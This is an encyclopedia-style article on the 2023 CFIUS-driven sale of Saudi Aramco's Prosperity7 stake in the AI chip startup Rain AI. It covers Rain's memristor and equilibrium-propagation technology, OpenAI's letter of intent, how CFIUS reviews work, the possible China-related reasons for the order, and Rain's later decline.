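# The forced sale of Saudi Aramco's stake in the AI chip startup Rain AI, 2023

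## Rain AI, its Saudi investor and the committee that reviews foreign investment

In February 2022 Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain Neuromorphics, a San Francisco startup that designed AI chips and later took the name Rain AI. Within two years the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for national-security risk, told the fund to undo the deal, and the fund sold its shares. Bloomberg reported this on 30 November 2023 in *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman*, citing people who asked to stay anonymous.

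Rain was a small company with no product on the market. It drew attention largely because of its best-known backer, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. OpenAI had signed a letter about buying Rain's chips.

### The chip Rain set out to build

Most processors store numbers in one place and do arithmetic in another, so they have to fetch numbers from memory before calculating with them. This uses a lot of energy in neural networks, which hold what they have learned in weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron acts on the next. A large language model has to read its weights from memory again for each word or word fragment it produces. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy for one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules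 for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

In-memory computing avoids moving data between memory and processor by calculating where the data are stored. Rain did this with memristors, resistors whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through them. A memristor retains its resistance, so it can store a weight, and it can also calculate with that weight because it is part of a circuit. Lee (2022), in *Chip designer mimicking brain, backed by Sam Altman, gets $25 million funding*, reported that Rain's chief executive, Gordon Wilson, told Reuters that memristors would act as artificial synapses on top of the silicon. Engineers call a chip neuromorphic when its circuits are modelled on the brain's neurons and synapses.

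The calculation uses school physics. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which is the inverse of resistance. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance a weight, the current is their product. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up. For example, 0.2 volts across a memristor of 3 millisiemens produces 0.6 milliamps, and 0.5 volts across one of 1 millisiemens produces 0.5 milliamps. If their outputs are joined, the wire carries 1.1 milliamps, which is the weighted sum that a neuron needs. A grid of memristors does this for a whole layer of neurons at once, without moving the weights.

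Such a circuit is analogue, so it works with continuous voltages and currents rather than the ones and zeros of a digital chip. It is efficient but less precise. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (Döll, Müller and Ulmann, 2025) reports that analogue computers typically resolve three or four decimal places. Training is harder still. The standard method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. In analogue hardware, this requires a separate circuit for the backward pass, and small mismatches between components accumulate from layer to layer. Engineers can correct them by converting the signals to digital form between layers, but the converters then use most of the power.

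Rain's solution was a different training method, equilibrium propagation. *Training End-to-End Analog Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (Kendall, Pantone and colleagues, 2020) showed how the same analogue circuit could both run a neural network and train it. Jack Kendall was Rain's co-founder and chief technology officer, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was a co-author. The method has two phases. In the free phase, the circuit receives an input as a set of voltages, and all its other voltages settle according to the laws of electricity. The output voltages are the network's answer. In the nudged phase, small currents push the outputs slightly towards the correct answer, and the circuit settles again.

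Each resistor now has two voltage drops on record, one from each phase. Kendall and colleagues proved that these two numbers are enough to say how the resistor should change. Write g for its conductance, L for the network's error and β for the strength of the nudge. As β shrinks towards zero,

∂L/∂g = (ΔV²nudged − ΔV²free) / 2β.

Training lowers a resistor's conductance if nudging the circuit towards the right answer increases the voltage drop across that resistor, and raises the conductance if the nudge reduces the drop. This adjustment uses no information from elsewhere in the circuit, so the method doesn't need a second circuit or converters between layers.

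The mathematics is sound, but the evidence in 2020 was thin. Kendall and colleagues simulated a circuit with 100 hidden neurons, which learned to recognise handwritten digits. After a week of computing, it misread 3.43% of the test images. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, misread 7.27%, and a similar software network with 500 hidden neurons misread 2.01%. The simulation left out the irregular behaviour of physical memristors, and the researchers thought that making conductances change reliably was perhaps the main remaining challenge. Five years later, Döll and colleagues were still studying that problem in simulation. They found that training converges robustly if a memristor's highest resistance is at least about ten times its lowest.

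### What Rain claimed and what it had

The company's announcements claimed much more than this. In its funding release, Rain Neuromorphics (2022) presented a "Neuromorphic Processing Unit", an analogue chip that could be trained as well as run, with room for tens of millions of artificial neurons. Rain said it was 1,000 times as energy-efficient as the best processors of the day, but did not name the processors or the task. This was an ambitious claim, since a thousandfold saving is about as large as the whole difference in energy between fetching a number and computing with it. Later figures were larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million* gives 100 times the processing power of graphics chips and 10,000 times the energy efficiency in training.

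Rain "taped out" its first chip, a prototype, in 2021, meaning that it finished the design and sent it for manufacture. Rain said the prototype worked, and Altman praised the company for getting that far on little money, but the release included no measurements from the prototype.

The design also kept changing. In its profile at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Rain described an earlier chip built from a mesh of memristive nanowires, with more than ten million neurons per square centimetre. According to the trade publication DCD, Rain told investors and the press in early 2022 that its future was fully analogue, but by late 2023 it said it was developing digital in-memory chips "based on neuromorphic principles". Prosperity7 had invested in a research programme. Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic chips are not yet ready for production use on the largest AI models, and they see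 more near-term promise in more conventional ways of computing in or near memory.

### The money

Rain started in 2017. Altman led its seed round (its first outside funding) in 2018, before the company went through Y Combinator. DCD, citing WIRED, reports that he personally invested more than $1 million.

Prosperity7 led the $25 million round in February 2022. It was a Series A, usually a startup's first large round from professional investors. Existing shareholders Buckley Ventures, Gaingels, Loup Ventures, Metaplanet and Pioneer Fund also invested. Rain listed individual backers too, including Altman, the Facebook engineer Jeff Rothschild and Scott Gray, a research engineer at OpenAI. The company planned to triple its staff within the year.

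Rain announced $25 million, and Bloomberg used the same number, but The Decoder, summarising deal documents that WIRED obtained, describes a $33 million round in April 2022, also led by Prosperity7. The larger sum may include money that arrived after the announcement, though this is a guess.

Prosperity7 is a $1 billion fund owned by Aramco Ventures, the corporate investment arm of Saudi Aramco. Clarke notes in *CFIUS review leads to AI startup losing Saudi backing* that Saudi Aramco is a state-owned company. The fund is named after Dammam Well No. 7, the first well to strike oil in commercial quantities in Saudi Arabia. It is based in Dhahran and had offices in Palo Alto, New York, Beijing and Shanghai when Aramco formally launched it in 2022.

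Aramco presented Prosperity7, the fund that invested in Rain, as a financial investor seeking returns from new technology well beyond the energy business. Aramco had a separate $500 million fund for technologies of strategic importance to the oil company itself. On paper, then, Prosperity7 had less interest than the other fund in what Rain's chips could do for Aramco. The separation was not complete, because Aramco also advertised access to its own resources and business network as a benefit for Prosperity7's portfolio companies.

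### OpenAI's letter of intent

In 2019, a year after Altman's investment, OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available. The purchase also depended on a successful pilot of the chips, a person with knowledge of the agreement told the technology news site The Information. OpenAI never bought any. In 2023 Rain told investors that it might ship its first hardware as early as October 2024. The company later came close to shutting down.

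Altman was chief executive of the customer and a shareholder in the supplier, so a purchase by OpenAI would have raised the value of his own stake. Even the letter could raise it, because the prospect of a $51 million order makes a young chip company much more attractive to investors. The documents for the round that Prosperity7 led cited both Altman's personal investment and the OpenAI letter as reasons to invest in Rain.

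OpenAI could walk away from everything it had committed to Rain, and in the end it spent nothing on Rain's chips. The Information treats Rain as an example of how little Altman's backing could be worth to a startup that hoped for OpenAI's business. These facts address the concern that OpenAI's money would go to its chief executive's investments. They do less to resolve the conflict of interest for Rain's other investors, who in 2022 were weighing a letter from OpenAI, a company run by one of Rain's shareholders.

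### How CFIUS works

The Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other full members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the US Trade Representative, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Labor take part ex officio, and five other White House offices observe. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the committee its authority, and it considers only a deal's effect on national security, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2023.

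A deal that falls under this authority is called a covered transaction. Foreign takeovers are covered, and a buyer can have control in the legal sense with much less than half the shares. The definition in the federal regulations, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, includes power that comes from a "dominant minority" of the votes, whether or not the owner uses it. Congress extended the authority in 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put the act into effect from 13 February 2020, two years before the Rain deal.

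Since then CFIUS has also been able to review some stakes that carry no control. For such a review, the American company must deal in critical technologies (mainly those on the government's export-control lists), critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also get access to technical information that is not public, a seat or an observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the sensitive part of the business. Lead investors in startups commonly ask for a board seat, so these reviews can cover venture capital deals. Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can qualify for an exemption from this part of the law, but Saudi investors cannot.

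Most filing is voluntary, with two main exceptions. One is that the parties must file if a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive American company and a foreign government has a substantial interest in that investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the threshold at 25% of the votes for the investor's stake in the company and 49% for the government's stake in the investor.

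Indirect holdings count. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.244 Substantial interest* gives an example in which a government owns 75% of company B, and B owns 49% of company A, the investor. The government's indirect interest in A is 75% of 49%, or 36.75%, which is below the 49% threshold. If B owned a majority of A, the rule would treat B as owning all of it, and the government's interest would be the full 75%. Prosperity7 appears to meet the 49% test easily, because the state owns Aramco and Aramco owns everything below it. It is less clear whether the fund met the 25% test. Neither Rain nor Bloomberg published the size of its stake, and because it was the lead investor in a $25 million round shared with at least five other funds, it may well have held less than a quarter of the votes.

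The other exception makes filing mandatory, even for a smaller stake, if the American company makes or develops a critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to the investor. It is not publicly known whether Rain's designs met that description in early 2022. If either exception applies, the parties must file at least 30 days before they close the deal. In 2023, CFIUS issued its first formal findings that companies had broken the mandatory-filing rules.

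Parties can file either a short declaration or a longer notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration and respond. It can clear the deal, request a notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from what they have sent. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more. In 2023, CFIUS cleared 66% of transactions during the initial 30-day assessment or 45-day review. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy in 2025* (2026) reports 440 covered transactions in 2022, the year of the Rain investment, and 347 in 2025.

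When CFIUS finds a risk, it first considers mitigation, which means setting conditions that reduce the risk while letting the investment stand, such as limits on what the investor may see. If no conditions seem adequate, it can refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and may block the deal or order a divestiture, the sale of the stake. Only the President can compel a sale, but the parties can withdraw and abandon the deal before the case reaches him, and an investor who expects to lose has good reason to do so.

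CFIUS can examine a completed deal that nobody reported to it, known as a non-notified transaction, if a member agency has reason to believe that the deal falls under the committee's authority and may raise a security concern. Parties who file and receive clearance get a "safe harbor", which bars a second review unless, for example, they gave false information or broke a mitigation agreement. This protection is the main reason to file when the law does not require it.

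The committee does nearly all of this in private. With narrow exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what the parties tell it, including the fact that they filed. The President must announce decisions publicly, so a presidential order to sell the Rain shares would have been on the public record. If Prosperity7 instead agreed to sell under pressure from the committee, outsiders would learn of it only if somebody involved chose to disclose it.

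## The order to sell and what became of Rain

Almost all public knowledge of the forced sale comes from one article Bloomberg published on 30 November 2023. People familiar with the matter, who did not want to be named, told Bloomberg that CFIUS had reviewed the Rain investment and had instructed Prosperity7 "sometime over the past year" to unwind it. Bloomberg did not say how many people it had spoken to, or whether they worked for the government, the fund or Rain.

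The name of the buyer has a different source. According to PitchBook, a firm that compiles data on private investments, Prosperity7 sold its stake to Grep VC, an investment firm in Silicon Valley. Later evidence fits this. Cerebral Valley's *Agents need faster chips*, an interview with two Rain managers, lists Grep VC among the company's investors and leaves out Prosperity7. (The managers mention DeepSeek's R1 model, so the interview dates from 2025 or later.)

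CFIUS confirmed nothing. Bloomberg, paraphrasing an emailed statement, reported that the committee could not comment on transactions it was reviewing, which a reader might take as an admission that a review was under way. Reuters' *US compels Saudi fund to exit Altman-backed AI chip startup* (2023) quoted the more guarded original wording, that CFIUS does not comment on transactions "that it may or may not be reviewing". Altman, Rain, Prosperity7 and Grep VC did not reply to Bloomberg.

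Reuters credited the rest of its story to Bloomberg, so that part is not independent confirmation. DCD later wrote that the government had forced the sale over national security concerns, but this adds little because CFIUS can act only on those grounds. The account is still believable because it is specific, PitchBook had a record of the sale, and nobody involved denied the story to Bloomberg. The sale is better supported than the order to sell, since the only evidence for the order is anonymous testimony.

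### Gaps in the public account

Bloomberg did not report how large Prosperity7's stake was or what Grep VC paid for it. Without a price, outsiders cannot tell whether the fund took a loss, which is a real risk in a forced sale. The date of the sale is not public either, but it was before 30 November 2023. If the anonymous sources were exact, CFIUS gave its instruction between late 2022 and late 2023, roughly 10 to 22 months after Rain announced the investment.

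It is also not public whether Rain and Prosperity7 had reported the deal to CFIUS, because the law keeps filings confidential. If they had filed in early 2022 and received clearance, the safe harbor would normally have protected them from a second review. An instruction to sell so long after the investment therefore suggests that they closed the deal without clearance.

The parties may never have filed, in which case CFIUS would have picked up the deal as a non-notified transaction. It could easily have done so, because Rain had named Prosperity7 as lead investor in a press release, and CFIUS uses media reports and commercial databases, among other sources, to find such deals. Or the parties may have submitted a declaration, received an inconclusive answer and gone ahead. CFIUS gave that answer to 14 declarations in 2022, and it does not protect a deal the way a clearance does. It seems simpler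 to suppose that nobody reported the deal, but this is an inference from the dates.

### A forced sale without a presidential order

Prosperity7 must have agreed to sell, though it may have felt it had little choice. Bloomberg wrote that the Biden administration had "forced" the fund to sell, but only the President can legally do that, and CFIUS recorded no presidential decisions in 2022 or 2023, the two years when the instruction could have come.

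According to a note to CFIUS's annual report for 2023, parties may agree to a full divestiture instead of having their case go to the President, and they typically carry it out by withdrawing their notice and abandoning the transaction. If the deal has already closed, the investor has to get rid of what it bought.

The parties must ask in writing to withdraw the notice, and CFIUS must approve the request, so they cannot keep the shares just by withdrawing. CFIUS can track what happens next, impose interim protections and attach conditions to its approval. It attached conditions in its letters for five abandoned deals in 2022 and six in 2023.

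An investor who expects to lose a CFIUS review can avoid a public order by selling quietly, and may keep more say over the buyer and the timing. A state-owned investor also has to consider its future dealings with the committee. For example, CFIUS can waive one of the mandatory filing rules for a government-linked investor that has a history of cooperating with the committee and shows that the government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2022 or 2023, so the prospect of one was a weak incentive.

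If nobody had reported the Rain deal, CFIUS would first have contacted the parties and asked for information. When the committee concludes that an unreported deal is a covered transaction and may raise security concerns, it requests a notice. If the parties refuse, any member agency can start a review. An investor could sell during these early exchanges. There would then be no notice to withdraw, so the sale would not appear among the abandoned deals in the committee's statistics.

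### The sale and the committee's figures

CFIUS publishes annual totals, which show how common such an outcome was.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of covered transactions | 286 | 233 |
| Notices withdrawn | 88 | 57 |
| Deals abandoned over security concerns | 12 | 9 |
| Deals abandoned for commercial reasons | 8 | 5 |
| Non-notified transactions examined | 84 | 60 |
| Formal requests to file such deals | 19 | 13 |
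| Notices from Saudi investors | 4 | 0 |
| Declarations from Saudi investors | 1 | 2 |
| Presidential decisions | 0 | 0 |

CFIUS names no deals in these tables. Nobody can identify the Rain case from them, or even establish that CFIUS counted it.

Most parties who withdrew a notice filed a new one, often to gain time for negotiating mitigation. The 12 and 9 deals abandoned over security concerns ended because CFIUS either found no mitigation that would work or proposed terms that the parties rejected. They were equal to about 4% of the notices in each year. If Prosperity7 left Rain this way, its case was unusual, though a deal ended this way nearly once a month.

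The counts of non-notified transactions are less comparable. For 2022 CFIUS counted deals that staff put before the committee, and for 2023 it counted inquiries that the Treasury opened, so the drop from 84 to 60 may partly reflect the change in method. The 19 requests in 2022 include eight for deals identified in earlier years. In both years the committee and its agencies also looked at thousands of other deals that never reached this stage. Unreported investments were therefore unlikely to lead to a formal request, and those that did were among the committee's most complicated cases.

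CFIUS counted no notices from Saudi investors in 2023. If the parties filed a notice and then withdrew it in order to sell, they would have had to file by the end of 2022, and the review and investigation would have ended by about April 2023. They could not have extended the process by refiling in 2023, because the count would have included the new notice. On these assumptions, CFIUS gave its instruction in the first months of the period that Bloomberg's sources described. The argument fails if CFIUS listed the fund under another country, or if Prosperity7 sold before anyone filed a notice.

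Filing with CFIUS was uncommon for Saudi investors. CFIUS counted 24 Saudi acquisitions of or investments in American companies that closed in 2023, with a known value of about $6.4 billion. In 2022 and 2023 together, Saudi investors filed only four notices and three declarations. CFIUS states that it screened the unreported deals through its procedures for non-notified transactions. If Prosperity7 did not file, it acted like most Saudi investors at the time, but CFIUS's response was unusual.

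### Rain after the sale

Rain changed its chief executive in late 2023. Gordon Wilson, a co-founder, held the job by 2021, according to *Gordon Hirsch Wilson*, a speaker biography from the chip industry trade association SEMI, and he still held it when Prosperity7 invested. DCD dates a leadership reshuffle to November 2023, the month of Bloomberg's article. William Passo was chief executive by the following May. When Rain was close to shutting down, The Information identified Jack Kendall, the co-founder who had led the company's early research, as chief executive, the third in about two years.

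The company could still raise money. Epic Venture Partners, an investor in Gainesville, Florida, where Rain started, put $8.1 million into a $25 million extension of the Series A round, according to PR Newswire's *Epic Venture Partners Invests $8.1m in Rain AI after Accelerated Customer Demand* (2024). Rain had by then raised more than $40 million in all, and Cerebral Valley later put the total at $53 million. Subtracting a $5 million seed round and the $25 million that Rain announced in 2022 leaves about $23 million, which would be nearly the whole extension. If the 2022 round was $33 million, as the deal documents obtained by WIRED indicate, the remainder is about $15 million. Some of this may have arrived before Prosperity7 left, but Epic announced its share six months after Bloomberg's story.

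Ross Pantone, Rain's head of product, told Cerebral Valley in an interview that after the Series A the company expanded its engineering team and began several chip projects. One produced a working test chip called Puget Sound, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made on its 6-nanometre process. The chip used digital in-memory computing and could run AI models that engineers had written with standard software. The interview contains no measurements of its speed or energy use. J-D Allegrucci, who had spent 17 years at Apple and led a team of nearly a thousand engineers there, joined Rain to run engineering.

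Rain's product plans kept changing even after it switched from analogue to digital chips. In May 2024 Passo spoke of running the largest language models on any device, and the planned uses included phones, drones and virtual-reality goggles. Rain was also in talks to license its designs to other companies, according to Epic's announcement. By the time of the interview, the plan was a data-centre chip called Ocean Beach for the largest reasoning models. The launch date slipped from October 2024 to 2025 in Epic's announcement, and Allegrucci then said that Ocean Beach would be on sale in 2026.

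Rain tried to raise $150 million but failed, and it looked for a buyer without finding one. The Information reported that Rain, by then eight years old, had "all but closed its doors" and that almost all its employees had left. OpenAI considered acquiring Rain but bought only some of its patents, which concerned ways to do AI calculations closer to a chip's memory. Rain had kept that idea through all its changes of design.

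### Did the forced sale cause the decline?

There is little evidence that the forced sale led to the change in Rain's leadership. DCD reported that Rain reshuffled its leadership after the government forced the sale, but did not say that one caused the other. The date of the sale is unknown, so it is unclear how much time passed between the two events. Wilson may have left because of the order, because the company was changing its technology, or for some unrelated reason.

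The sale probably cost Rain no cash directly. When one investor sells shares to another, the buyer pays the seller, and the company keeps what it received when it first issued them. If PitchBook was right about Grep VC, Rain kept the money from 2022. Rain would have spent cash if it had bought back the shares itself, but PitchBook's record does not suggest that it did.

The order could have hurt Rain's later fundraising. Startups often rely on existing investors to put money into the next round, and Rain had lost the fund that led its largest one. Other foreign investors may have worried that CFIUS would force them to sell too, and American investors might have wondered who would be allowed to buy the company one day. These effects are plausible and would have mattered most for a round as large as $150 million, but no investor or potential buyer has publicly cited CFIUS as a reason for staying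 away.

Even without the order, Prosperity7 probably would not have rescued Rain on its own. It was a $1 billion fund, so covering the whole $150 million round would have put 15% of its money into one startup. It could have funded part of the round and perhaps attracted other investors, but only if it still believed in the company.

Investors had other reasons to doubt Rain. It had been working since 2017 but had no product on sale. It had moved from analogue to digital chips and from small devices to data centres, and each new plan came with a later launch date. Allegrucci recalled that Rain had "more or less a skeleton crew" when he joined, so the company had to rebuild its team while designing its first commercial chip. Its rivals were far ahead. Bloomberg noted in 2023 that Nvidia dominated the market and that dozens of startups were already trying to make cheaper or more efficient chips.

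DCD reported in late 2023 that OpenAI, Rain's best-known prospective customer, had considered starting its own chip business and had hired the former head of Google's AI chip programme to lead its hardware work. Investors who had seen OpenAI's letter of intent as a reason to back Rain now had to consider that OpenAI might design its own chips.

These problems are enough to explain why Rain failed. The forced sale may have made them harder to survive, but after losing its Saudi investor Rain raised more money, hired experienced engineers and produced a working test chip. Its final difficulties began when it needed a much larger sum to turn that chip into a product.

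## Possible reasons for the order

Nobody has published an official reason for the order, and Bloomberg reported none from its anonymous sources. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the parties, the dates and CFIUS's general criteria. The most convincing one is that the committee did not want an investor with growing business in China to see an American AI chip design up close.

### The investor's links to China

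Bloomberg placed the order in the context of growing American resistance to investors "regarded as having close ties with China". It had described this trend a week earlier in a story that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Mideast wealth funds draw greater U.S. scrutiny over China ties* (2023). People with direct knowledge said officials were reviewing more than half a dozen acquisitions, including some by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and two Abu Dhabi state funds. The value of Gulf funds' deals in China had risen from about $100 million in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2023. *How SWFs Should Prepare and Respond to Increased CFIUS Scrutiny* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described the same trend but said scrutiny had "reportedly" increased, so it may have relied on press reports.

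Aramco had large investments of its own in China. In March 2023 it and two Chinese partners were about to start building a refinery and petrochemical complex in the country's north-east, according to Digital Refining's *Aramco JV HAPCO to commence construction of major refinery and petrochemical complex* (2023). Aramco held 30% of the venture, and NORINCO Group, a state-owned arms manufacturer, held 51%. Arab News' *Aramco seals $3.4bn deal for stake in Rongsheng Petrochemical Co* reports another large investment. Oil and chemical plants have no obvious use for Rain's designs, but a security official might still worry about these investments because they gave Chinese state companies some influence over Aramco, which owned Prosperity7.

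The fund's Chinese investments were closer to Rain's field. *Prosperity7 Ventures*, a list of the trade publication AVCJ's articles about the fund, shows three deals in July and August 2022. Prosperity7 joined a $150 million round for Jaka Robotics and led rounds of $35 million for the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine and $60 million for Zilliz, a software developer with Chinese origins. In 2023 it invested twice in Hyperview, which supplies driver-assistance systems to Chinese carmakers. Raed Twaily, the fund's head of business development, called China "a natural focus area" in AVCJ's *Deal focus*, because new technologies came mainly from China and the United States.

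Rain hoped to sell chips that could run AI on little power, which robots and cars need. Prosperity7 therefore had stakes in both an American chip designer and Chinese companies that might one day have wanted Rain's chips. Venture funds ordinarily benefit from such connections, but these would be an obvious worry for CFIUS. Nobody has reported any exchange between Rain and the Chinese companies.

Some of the Saudi links to China that appear in accounts of the case came too late to explain the order. The Saudi Central Bank (2023) announced a currency swap worth up to 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) with its Chinese counterpart on 20 November 2023. Bloomberg's story on Rain appeared ten days later, and CFIUS had probably ordered the sale well before the swap. At most, the swap is a sign of warmer relations between the two countries.

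Prosperity7's investment in Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large AI models, cannot have been a cause of the order because it came too late. Schwartz (2025), in *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence*, dates the investment to 31 May 2024, which is the date of the newspaper report he cites and six months after Bloomberg's story on Rain. The fund joined a $400 million financing that valued Zhipu at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu*. Schwartz predicts that Saudi Arabia will give up Chinese AI if Washington insists, but the Zhipu deal suggests that losing the Rain stake had not been enough to persuade Prosperity7 to do so.

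The main weakness of the China explanation is that the reported fears were mostly about the United Arab Emirates (UAE), not Saudi Arabia. The Spokesman-Review reported that officials worried technology reaching the UAE might end up in China, and that Abu Dhabi faced the closest scrutiny. No source ties the Rain order to a particular Chinese company or investment.

### The technology

Rain worked in a field that CFIUS treats as sensitive. Its report for 2023 lists companies that "design integrated circuits" among the businesses whose foreign investors can raise security concerns, because many military and other security systems depend on semiconductors.

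In *Executive Order 14083*, issued two months before the earliest likely date of the instruction, President Biden (2022) directed the committee to consider a deal's effect on American technological leadership, including in microelectronics and artificial intelligence, and whether the deal could lead to technical advances that might undermine national security. The committee was also to consider an investor's "relevant third-party ties", meaning commercial, investment or other links to foreign people, companies or governments that might make the deal a threat. Aramco's joint venture with NORINCO and Prosperity7's stakes in Chinese startups are links of this kind.

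The executive order fits the Rain case closely, but CFIUS may not have needed it. The order gave the committee no new powers, and Akin Gump's *Executive Order Outlines Expansive National Security Considerations for CFIUS* (2022) advised that it did not significantly change how the committee had been assessing risk. The Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS* points out that Biden's wording covers what a foreign buyer might gain as well as what the United States might lose. This matters for Rain because the company stayed in San Francisco and kept its engineers, so the United States stood to lose little from having a Saudi shareholder, but somebody else might have learned how to build the chip.

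An investor could have learned little from Rain in 2022, when it had only a prototype, and part of what was visible in the first months concerned the analogue design that Rain later dropped. But CFIUS can object to an investment even at this early stage. The law firm Freshfields describes CFIUS's concern as "future-looking and anticipatory", and says that the committee may see a risk in purely commercial inventions whose security uses are not yet obvious. An early investor may also watch a design develop, which a later customer cannot do.

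Saudi investments of this kind were rare enough to stand out. CFIUS reviewed 153 acquisitions of American critical-technology companies in 2023. Its breakdown by country, which counts a case again if it was refiled, has one entry for Saudi Arabia, five for the UAE and seven for China. CFIUS does not name the company in the Saudi entry, and Rain may not have counted as a critical-technology company.

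### State ownership

Foreign government control is one of the factors that Congress requires CFIUS to consider. A state can have motives other than profit, and can tell a company it owns what to do. Prosperity7 was an especially clear case because it had no private investors. Twaily told AVCJ that Aramco was the fund's only source of money, which allowed it to back companies for a long time without worrying about market conditions. Startups like such investors, but a security reviewer will find it harder to rule out a political motive when an investor is under little pressure to make a quick profit.

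State ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because American officials allowed much larger Saudi state investments. Schwartz lists PIF's $3.5 billion stake in the ride-hailing company Uber, its $20 billion investment in a Blackstone infrastructure programme, and its majority stake in the electric-car maker Lucid, in which it had invested $8 billion. Prosperity7, by contrast, had only led a $25 million round at Rain. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala also kept investing in the United States. A week after the Rain story, Bloomberg (2023) quoted one of its executives calling the country "still the best destination for capital".

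The comparison is loose because none of these companies was an AI chip startup. It suggests that CFIUS objected to state investors in AI chips rather than to state investors in general. Even this conclusion may be too strong, since the committee later cleared an investment by the Abu Dhabi company G42 in the American AI chip maker Cerebras.

### The connection to OpenAI

Sam Altman's involvement made the sale news. It may also have prompted the order, but the dates show only that this is possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, exactly a year before Bloomberg's article, so CFIUS gave its instruction during the year in which OpenAI became famous. Altman was also looking for money in the Middle East for a new AI chip venture, code-named Tigris. Bloomberg could not establish whether Rain was connected to Tigris or whether Altman was still active in Rain.

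There is no evidence beyond this coincidence. Prosperity7's stake in Rain gave it no rights in OpenAI or access to its models. OpenAI's letter of intent may have made Rain look more important to CFIUS, as a possible supplier to a leading AI company. But the committee would have had grounds to examine a chip designer with a Saudi state investor regardless of its customers.

### Control of exports and control of ownership

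While CFIUS was dealing with Rain, the Commerce Department was limiting the sale of advanced AI chips to the Gulf. It had restricted exports to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the licence requirement to more than 20 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*. Sellers now needed a licence to send these countries controlled chips or related software and technology. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains that the countries presented a heightened risk of diversion to China. The rules took effect on 17 November 2023, as Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) notes, less than two weeks before the Rain story.

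The export rules restrict sales by product and destination, whoever owns the seller, so the government can allow one shipment and refuse the next. Nvidia, an American company, had to comply. Its finance chief told investors that some shipments to China and parts of the Middle East needed licences and others needed advance notice. Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other affected markets had accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

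CFIUS looks at who owns a company and what rights come with the shares. A foreign investor can sit on the board, influence which chip the company designs next and see unpublished plans, even if the company exports no chips. Rain had no chips to export in 2023, so a limit on shipments would not have affected it. Export controls overlap with CFIUS reviews, because an American company may need an export licence to share controlled technical information with a foreign investor. But the licence requirement covers only technology on the control lists, and a design may be valuable before the lists cover it.

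CFIUS can clear a deal if other laws adequately address the risk. If it insisted on a sale at Rain, it presumably thought that export law did not. This may be partly because the wider licence rules for Saudi Arabia did not yet exist in early 2023, when the committee's filing figures suggest it gave the instruction. The order and the export rules are best read as two responses to a similar worry about China, and nothing shows that one led to the other.

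### Why conditions might not have been enough

CFIUS usually responded to a security risk by placing conditions on the deal rather than forcing a sale. In 2023 it cleared 35 notices after agreeing or imposing such conditions, while in nine others the parties abandoned the deal over security concerns. The obvious condition for Rain would have been to bar Prosperity7 from technical information. CFIUS also uses voting trusts, in which somebody else votes the investor's shares, and can require a government-approved security officer or limits on visits by foreign nationals. It could also have prevented Prosperity7 from increasing its stake without approval.

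Such conditions need supervision. By the end of 2023 the committee was monitoring 246 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies made 43 site visits that year. A large company can pay for security staff and independent audits, but these would have been a heavy burden for a startup short of engineers. Officials may also have doubted that a small team could keep its lead investor away from its main technical secrets for years.

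Imposing conditions at Rain would also have left Prosperity7's links to China unchanged. CFIUS would have needed to know much about the fund and its owner to judge those links. The Spokesman-Review reported that the committee asked several Gulf funds for access to their internal books, and that they balked at opening their full records to a foreign government. Nobody has said that Prosperity7 was one of them. If it was, CFIUS may have found it easier to end the investment than to check how the fund used what it learned.

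It is also possible that CFIUS offered conditions and Prosperity7 refused them. Bloomberg's sources said CFIUS instructed the fund to unwind the investment, which suggests that the committee saw no workable conditions, but the sources may have left out earlier negotiations.

A sale ends an investor's future access but cannot remove what the investor already knows, and Prosperity7 had been a shareholder for many months. CFIUS can require the destruction of sensitive information or set other terms when it lets parties withdraw. It is not known whether it did so here.

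### The dispute over secrecy

Gulf investors complain that CFIUS takes too long and that its decisions are hard to understand. They also dislike having to leave a deal after completing it, and Martin (2026), in *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*, gives the Rain sale as an example. PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said in 2025 that the fund could invest much more in the United States without the restrictions. The complaint is reasonable, because another fund considering an American chip startup cannot tell from the Rain case whether it should avoid chips, sell its Chinese holdings or ask for fewer rights.

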